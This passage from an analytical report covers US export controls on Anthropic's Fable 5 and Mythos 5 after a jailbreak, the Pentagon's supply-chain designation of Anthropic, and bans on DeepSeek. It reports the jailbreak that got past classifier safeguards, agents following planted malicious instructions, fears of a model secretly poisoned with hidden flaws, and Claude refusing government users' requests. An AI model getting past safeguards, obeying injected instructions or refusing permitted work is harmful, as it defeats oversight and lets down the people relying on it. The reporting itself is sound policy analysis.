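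The remaining question is whether giving users access to a model counts as a release of technology. A user sends a prompt and gets text back without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

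Commerce's best reply is probably that someone can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts ordinary software's object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Distillation is also a better reason to stop mass querying by suspicious accounts than to cut off someone who asks ten questions a day.

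Congress has given some sign that existing law falls short. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein thinks the House acted because export controls have not traditionally covered software used over the internet. He still found the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before the letter became public. The Harvard essay considers the letter and judges its legal backing novel and uncertain, which seems the better reading.

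Legion, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may get faster results by cooperating than by suing. That is sensible advice for a company whose newest product is off the market, but if companies follow it, Commerce can use a doubtful power with little risk that a judge will rule on it in time.

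### How serious was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of caring more about keeping its product on sale than about safety. If he was right, the model had already been on the market too long after three days.

Anthropic responded by trying the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so customers could keep using several that had passed this test.

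Anthropic also says the jailbreak got through only the outermost layer of protection. The company sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small classifier error doesn't let a dangerous request through. It calls this a safety margin. In its view, Amazon's method unlocked some routine defensive work inside the margin but none of the hacking ability that sets Mythos apart.

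Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion. It reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but this, too, is Anthropic's account. But Anthropic named the models it tested, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Outsiders have no similar way to check Sacks's phrase about a cyber weapon.

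The government could reply that one bypass of such a capable model suggests there are others, and that it should not wait for a worse one. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every strong model. Anthropic warned, in a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The warning is fair unless officials can say how bad a jailbreak has to be before they act. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

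More than 100 cybersecurity leaders objected in a letter that the order had taken a tool away from defenders. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings as saying that Amazon's team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". She said the government had hurt its own interests with its response.

This objection is in tension with Anthropic's defence. If weaker models could find the same flaws, defenders could have replaced Fable with those models and lost little, at least for this kind of work. Their larger loss was Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used Mythos, so the jailbreak justifies restricting Mythos less than it justifies restricting Fable. The White House's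 reported worry about Chinese access to Mythos may explain the restrictions on that model, although it explains a ban on Chinese users better than a ban on British ones.

People who want more regulation also objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose writer claims to have backed every serious attempt to make AI oversight reviewable, argued that the shutdown had not increased safety. The shutdown did allow time to improve a classifier, but whether that was worth much depends on whether Sacks or Anthropic was right about the flaw.

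### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again the next day. Anthropic said at the time that it was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos for its other partners in the US and abroad. Officials evidently kept some say over access after the licence requirement ended.

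Anthropic had trained a new classifier in the meantime. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the settlement inconveniences ordinary programmers too.

The company also promised the government expanded pre-release access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and technical staff to help test them. It promised to notify officials of serious jailbreaks, send them its reports on attackers before publication, and set aside "significant" computing power for government testing and research. Some of this extends work that Anthropic and the government had been doing for nearly two years.

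Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a vaguer explanation, writing of two weeks' work to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

The terms are some evidence about the government's motives. The classifier addresses the complaint that led to the order. The computing power and joint research do not, and a government would want them from any leading developer. But the published terms did not require Anthropic to drop its lawsuit against the Pentagon or relax its limits on military use, as they probably would have if the order had been a way to win that dispute.

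Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have since begun to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. Sacks would presumably have disagreed, but with a common scale both sides would at least have known which facts they needed to establish.

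### GPT-5.6 and release by permission

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes Altman telling the public that this was "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and the public got the model on 9 July. The government had delayed a finished model by 13 days without a legal order.

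Accounts differ on who chose the first users. OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Altman's remark to his staff about customer-by-customer approval is a much stronger claim. It was reported second-hand, but it fits the June executive order, under which officials and developers select early partners together.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That is partly right. No law required OpenAI to wait, but after what happened to Anthropic, a request works much like a licence requirement, at least while companies believe that Commerce would send another letter.

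The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but did not publish it. In mid-October Conner, who also wrote the think tank's critique, still could not determine which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether participating developers could share their models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain, whose officials reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

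The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that published criteria state which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency rather than a patchable bug, how long the notice period is, and how to appeal. Some technical tests may have to stay secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them, but the government could publish the notice period and the right of appeal without helping an attacker.

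### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By autumn the government was also asking companies to control their models before release. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, an independent committee to supervise the teams, and outside auditors, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

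Trump then created a task force to coordinate federal work on advanced AI, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported on 4 October. The task force's chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to examine the risks and recommend what the federal government should do, so his recommendations are due in February 2027.

Clayton also argues against restriction on national security grounds. In an interview on 30 September, he called superintelligence a national security issue and rejected a pause in development, saying other countries would carry on without the United States. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Force is chartered to address AI threats while preventing overregulation.

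According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the Force held its first meeting in mid-October and asked the President's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the misuse of biology, and "model control and accountability". The third goes beyond Commerce's letter of 12 June, which restricted only who could use the two models. The Force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned them that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

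Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. It is also to have announced how it will check that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

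If companies keep these promises, they may catch the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and the published milestones include no test that a model must pass before release. The milestones also don't limit the government's use of export controls, so it could send another "is informed" letter under the accord, as it did the first.

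*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft on 4 December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A draft of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, though most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Such a law would largely remove the doubt about whether access counts as an export. Officials would still have to decide how dangerous a jailbreak is, and in June they had no agreed way to do that.

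### Why the letter can't recall open weights

The June letter worked because Fable 5's users, including those who reached it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, had no copy of the model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the letter three days later would have come too late to stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

The remedy that ended the dispute, adding a classifier, also depends on hosting. Anthropic could add one because every request to Fable passed through systems the company could change. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave the classifier out and can often train the model to stop refusing requests.

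The government is in a much stronger position before a model is published, while there is still something to withhold. Weights are the clearest case of technology under the export rules, and anyone who posts them on the open internet sends them abroad. After publication, the rules may not apply, because they exempt software that is already in wide circulation. The Harvard Law Review essay traces that exemption to free-speech values, so an American developer might well challenge an order not to publish.

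An American export order would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its own model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2.7, has published the weights of its leading models. According to Anthropic, Kimi could do everything in Amazon's report that had alarmed Washington.

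## Can a government keep an AI system out of its armed forces?

The US government can keep an AI model out of its armed forces by not buying it, although it could not have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing Kimi. Two American courts have ruled on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and neither doubted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude, the company's main model. They disagreed about what else it could do. The Pentagon also wanted its contractors to stop using Claude in their work, so it declared Anthropic, an American company, a risk to national security.

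The Pentagon turned against Anthropic and excluded Claude because the company refused to accept fewer limits on military AI, not because the model seemed too powerful for soldiers to use. The two sides were fighting over whether the government that uses the system or the company that trains it should govern its behaviour.

### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed history. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let these agencies analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic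 a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

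Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, Anthropic did not consider it enough for a use to be lawful, arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law does not address. For example, American agencies can often buy commercial data about people's movements without a warrant. An agency could use a model to combine such data on millions of people into files that analysts would not have had time to compile, possibly without breaking any law.

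The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If he meant it, the two exceptions would hardly have restricted the Pentagon in practice. It objected to a supplier having any say at all. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on 24 February that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over it.

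The Pentagon had some practical reasons to worry about a veto. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. An officer can hardly run an operation that way. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a particular operation. But Michael's account of the meeting comes from his declaration in the lawsuit, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic did not object to that operation.

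Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused. He also warned that he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The first threat implied that Claude was too risky for the military to use, even though the second implied that the military needed it.

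### The orders of 27 February

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

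Taken literally, Hegseth's post barred a firm that sold boots to the army from buying Claude for its own accountants. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this. But several civilian agencies began complying with Trump's order the day he issued it, and law firms warned defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. The government's whole rationale for the designation that the California court reviewed was a four-page memo by Michael, dated Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

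### Two laws on risky suppliers

Hegseth used two statutes. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a global computer industry left military systems open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statutes look similar, but the government has to show different things under each.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
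| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person may do | sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage the product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Finding the official must make | exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | the same |
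| Steps before acting | consult procurement officials and explain the decision to Congress; Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by its intelligence chief | give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | federal district court | the D.C. Circuit |

A company that openly states what its product will not do fits the first definition poorly, because it is hard to call such a company an adversary engaged in subversion. It is easier to argue that the company has "manipulated" its product, if that word does not imply anything sinister.

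Neither designation was as broad as Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department told the California court that the first designation still let contractors use Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. The department said they could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. Under the second designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

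### What the California court decided

Judge Rita Lin suspended the presidential directive, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the statute allowed officials to brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

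Much of her ruling depends on how the Pentagon runs Claude. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn statements that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers type. Claude also can't receive small updates. Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they replace the old one. The government did not dispute any of this.

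By the summer, the government had changed its argument. Its lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the danger was a future model that Anthropic had secretly poisoned. The federal court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do this. Many other suppliers could try the same with their own updates, and the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

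Lin held that distrust was not enough under § 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth told six congressional committees that less intrusive measures were not available, but neither his letters nor the rest of the record discussed any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

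She then considered the First Amendment, which required the government to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Michael's memo made that difficult, because it listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. The two limits had been in force for about two years without anyone recording a security concern. Lin also found a violation of due process, because the government had barred Anthropic without warning and had given no urgent reason for doing so.

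The Pentagon's change of argument counts heavily against it, because an official who really fears that a company can switch off his weapons doesn't usually drop that fear within weeks of the company's lawsuit. Lin also relied on the government's continued dealings with Anthropic, including talks about using Mythos. These dealings are weaker evidence, since a government may want a product while distrusting its maker. But she cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was among the first agencies to deploy Mythos. If the reports are right, the department was installing one Anthropic model while telling contractors to remove the others.

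Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The Pentagon may end its contracts with Anthropic in the ordinary way, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had no constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using the company's products. The government lost because of how it excluded the company and its reasons for doing so.

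### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The second designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic did badly from the start. On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one private company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges already named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation in the text printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

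On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it.

The majority began with Claude's refusals. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and Katsas wrote that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In one such episode, described in the California record, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, which was using the commercial version in 2025. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Lin treated this as a customer complaint that the company had dealt with. The majority took such refusals as evidence that Claude might not work when the government needed it. They are evidence of that, but a health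 agency's trouble with a commercial product doesn't help much in estimating how often Claude Gov would refuse a soldier.

The court next considered Anthropic's power over the model. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after installation. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The key step in Katsas's reasoning, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, was that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

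Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual and that the company could not enforce them technically. This is compatible with the other finding if Lin's concerns the model now installed and the other concerns the next one. Anthropic cannot change a model on a military server, but it could train a successor to refuse whatever the contract forbids. Testing would probably expose a model that refused every request about weapons, but it might miss one that refused only in a rare situation nobody had thought to test.

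That is a real weakness of testing, but other models share it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. Both remarks apply to any large language model, including those of the suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. They are a good reason to be slow about putting such models in charge of weapons, but a weaker reason to exclude a single company that had asked the Pentagon for that caution.

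The case depended largely on whether a supplier's intent matters. Anthropic argued that § 4713 covers only suppliers with bad motives, because the definition also mentions sabotage and malicious functions. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" neutrally to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Anthropic's later petition quotes this wording, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under the majority's reading, § 4713 concerns what a supplier does to its product, regardless of motive.

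The text gives this interpretation some support. The 2010 law refers to an adversary and the 2018 law to any person, and a court should hesitate to treat the two as the same. But every software company arranges and controls its own product, so the word "manipulate" excludes almost nobody. The limits have to come from two other requirements in the statute: the manipulation must serve to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how the product works, and the official must find exclusion necessary. A trained refusal arguably denies the buyer a function, and that includes Claude's refusal to help make biological or chemical weapons, which the opinion gives as an example of Anthropic's restrictions. A Secretary is unlikely to call that refusal a security risk, but the definition as the majority reads it would not prevent it.

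On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. Hegseth had invoked the statute's exception for urgent cases, which allows late notice. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That requirement makes it harder to see why the Pentagon couldn't have waited a week or two for Anthropic's reply, though it doesn't prove that there was no risk, since a military that relies on a system needs time to replace it.

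The two courts also deferred to the Pentagon to different degrees. The D.C. Circuit held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job, and it asked, roughly, whether a reasonable official could have worried about Claude. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on security, but she also asked whether security concerns had actually motivated Hegseth. On the same facts, a judge could find that such a worry was reasonable but that it was not Hegseth's actual motive. The judges' approaches may therefore explain the different outcomes as much as the wording of the two laws does.

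### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson thought her colleagues had read the statute far too broadly. In the passages that MeriTalk reports, she argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's approach, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

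Her point about openness is strong, since the Pentagon could plan around limits it knew about. The dissent is weaker on the words "any person", which on their face include Americans. She seems to read those words in light of the harm Congress had in mind. Many judges would accept that reading, but others, evidently including Katsas and Rao, would keep to the text.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, has made the Pentagon's best case outside the courts. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by saying "national security", but thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a fair criticism of the terms Anthropic wanted, but it better explains why the Pentagon might refuse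 to sign them than why it also had to designate the company. In court, the Pentagon argued that designation was needed because ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memo and that existing rules on barring suppliers already seem to cover subcontractors.

Soon after the February orders, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, accepted that Claude raised some real questions about a vendor's reliability but argued that the designation went beyond what the law authorised. The California court has since agreed about one statute, while the D.C. Circuit has disagreed about the other.

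On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's summary of the petition, Anthropic claims that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also claims that the Secretary bypassed the statute's protections, that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due-process precedents, and that the court ignored evidence of retaliation. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that the company also warned that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

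A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, and other former national-security officials filed in support of Anthropic. They argued that its position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). These officials know what armed forces need from suppliers, so their support makes it harder to present the case as a contest between soldiers and a software company, though it isn't evidence of what Hegseth was thinking in February.

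On 10 November, the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, urged the court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government argued in its reply on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to reconcile with the majority's reading of "manipulate", which would apply to any supplier that trains a model to refuse something. The full court had not announced a decision by that date.

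The § 4713 designation stands for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as an active legal requirement despite Anthropic's victory in California. Lin's ruling, however, bars the civilian agencies it covers from carrying out the President's order. The Pentagon has therefore kept Claude out of its contractors' military work, at least on paper, while other parts of the government can still buy it.

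### DeepSeek and other foreign models

Governments have excluded Chinese models with far less argument. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within about two weeks, the US Navy had told its personnel not to use DeepSeek's models, and Texas, Taiwan and Australia had barred them from government devices or offices. Congress later included a ban for the Pentagon in the defence act for 2026.

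The evidence at the time was mostly about where users' data goes. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores the data in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Researchers at the security company Wiz also found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database that included users' chat histories. This doesn't show that Chinese officials have read a foreign civil servant's chats, but an employer doesn't need proof of that to keep its staff from typing confidential material into the app.

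Tests of the models themselves came later. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That is a good reason not to give such an agent access to military files, but it is evidence of weak security rather than disloyalty. The department that reported it also promotes American industry.

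The case against a foreign supplier is that a foreign government can give it orders. Beijing could require DeepSeek to hand over data or alter a model and keep quiet about it, and an American court could do little to make the company honour a contract. Anthropic is subject to American courts, its staff had gone through American security vetting, and it had told the Pentagon in writing what it would not do. So it is reasonable to exclude a Chinese supplier on general grounds that would not justify excluding an American one. Section 3252 refers to adversaries, so it fits this kind of risk much better than a dispute over contract terms.

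Foreign suppliers also have weaker legal protection, but some still have procedural rights. The Northern District of California notes that a foreign actor may have no due-process rights. Yet on 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The court held that, unless there was a specific need for urgency, the Pentagon had to notify Hesai first, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. The court refused to presume that a reply would have made no difference.

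Five weeks later the same court decided against Anthropic. According to the company's petition, the majority called the procedural shortfalls harmless because an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The rulings may be consistent, since the two cases arose under different laws and § 4713 has its own exception for urgency. Hesai won the right to be heard, but the court left its label in place while sending the matter back to the Pentagon. Anthropic, an American company with a Top Secret clearance, failed to win the right to be heard before its exclusion.

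The argument about data is limited too, because an army that runs DeepSeek's published weights on its own isolated servers sends nothing to China. The remaining danger is that someone trained a hidden flaw into the model, such as a tendency to write insecure code for certain users. The Pentagon's lawyers raised the same fear about Claude, but it is more plausible for DeepSeek, since a hostile government could order such a flaw and has a reason to want it. Whether a ban on weights running on a government's own machines is justified depends on how far anyone can trust tests for such flaws, whereas banning the app needs little more justification than its privacy policy.

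## Which decisions and legal rights are closed to AI systems?

An army that excludes Claude or DeepSeek can still give the same job to another model, but governments have said that a few decisions should not be made by any AI system. The most important is the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some American states have also ruled out legal personhood for AI systems, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with security.

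### Who may launch nuclear weapons

The security argument for restriction is clearest for nuclear launch decisions. Nobody can undo a mistaken launch, and keeping AI out of the decision sacrifices little because every nuclear-armed state has people who can give the order. The main argument for automation is that an enemy's first strike might kill those people. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, but by most accounts it still left the last step to officers in a bunker.

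The safeguard is usually called a "human in the loop". In 2012 the US Defense Department defined this, for weapons in general, to mean that an operator must select and authorise each specific target. A human "on the loop" can only stop a weapon that would otherwise proceed. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects what the nuclear powers have promised. The main commitments differ in scope and legal force.

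| Commitment | What must stay human | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | political pledge, in a working paper for a treaty conference |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | joint affirmation by two leaders, not a treaty |
| US Congress, December 2024 | "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions | enacted statement of policy |
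| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications | not binding |
| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions | national policy, which a later president can change |

The 2022 pledge is the broadest of the national promises because it covers the actions that inform a decision, such as assessing whether an attack is under way. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. Under their wording, an AI system could read the radar data, report incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as a person chose what to do.

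The statement was narrow, but it was a diplomatic success for Washington. The News International reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledges. China partly did so six months later. Russia has since said that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define them. The Trump administration restated the US position in May 2026, which is mildly reassuring because it has dropped many of its predecessor's other AI policies.

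### What Congress actually enacted

Section 1638 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 is the only one of these commitments in a national statute. It declares a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy covers how weapons function, how crews check that an order is genuine, and the human actions needed to carry out a presidential decision. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the passage nearly in full.

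The section is weaker than it sounds. Congress wrote "should not" rather than "may not", and according to AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, the section's title calls it a "sense of Congress", a label Congress normally gives to opinions. Congress also welcomed some military uses of AI in the section, including strategic communications and the modelling of weapons, according to National Law Review. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says that the policy allows AI in early warning while keeping final authorisation "firmly under human control". Encode is an advocacy group that helped develop the section, and its claim about final authorisation goes further than the text. Congress protected the human steps that follow a president's decision but took for granted that the president makes it.

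A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* is closer to a real prohibition. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation, but would still permit AI to recommend one. Congress usually puts such rules in the annual defence bill, and the Center for American Progress has urged it to include limits on military AI in the bill for 2027. But War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in July 2026 in protest at the war with Iran, and that it had not moved by the autumn.

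### The vote at the United Nations

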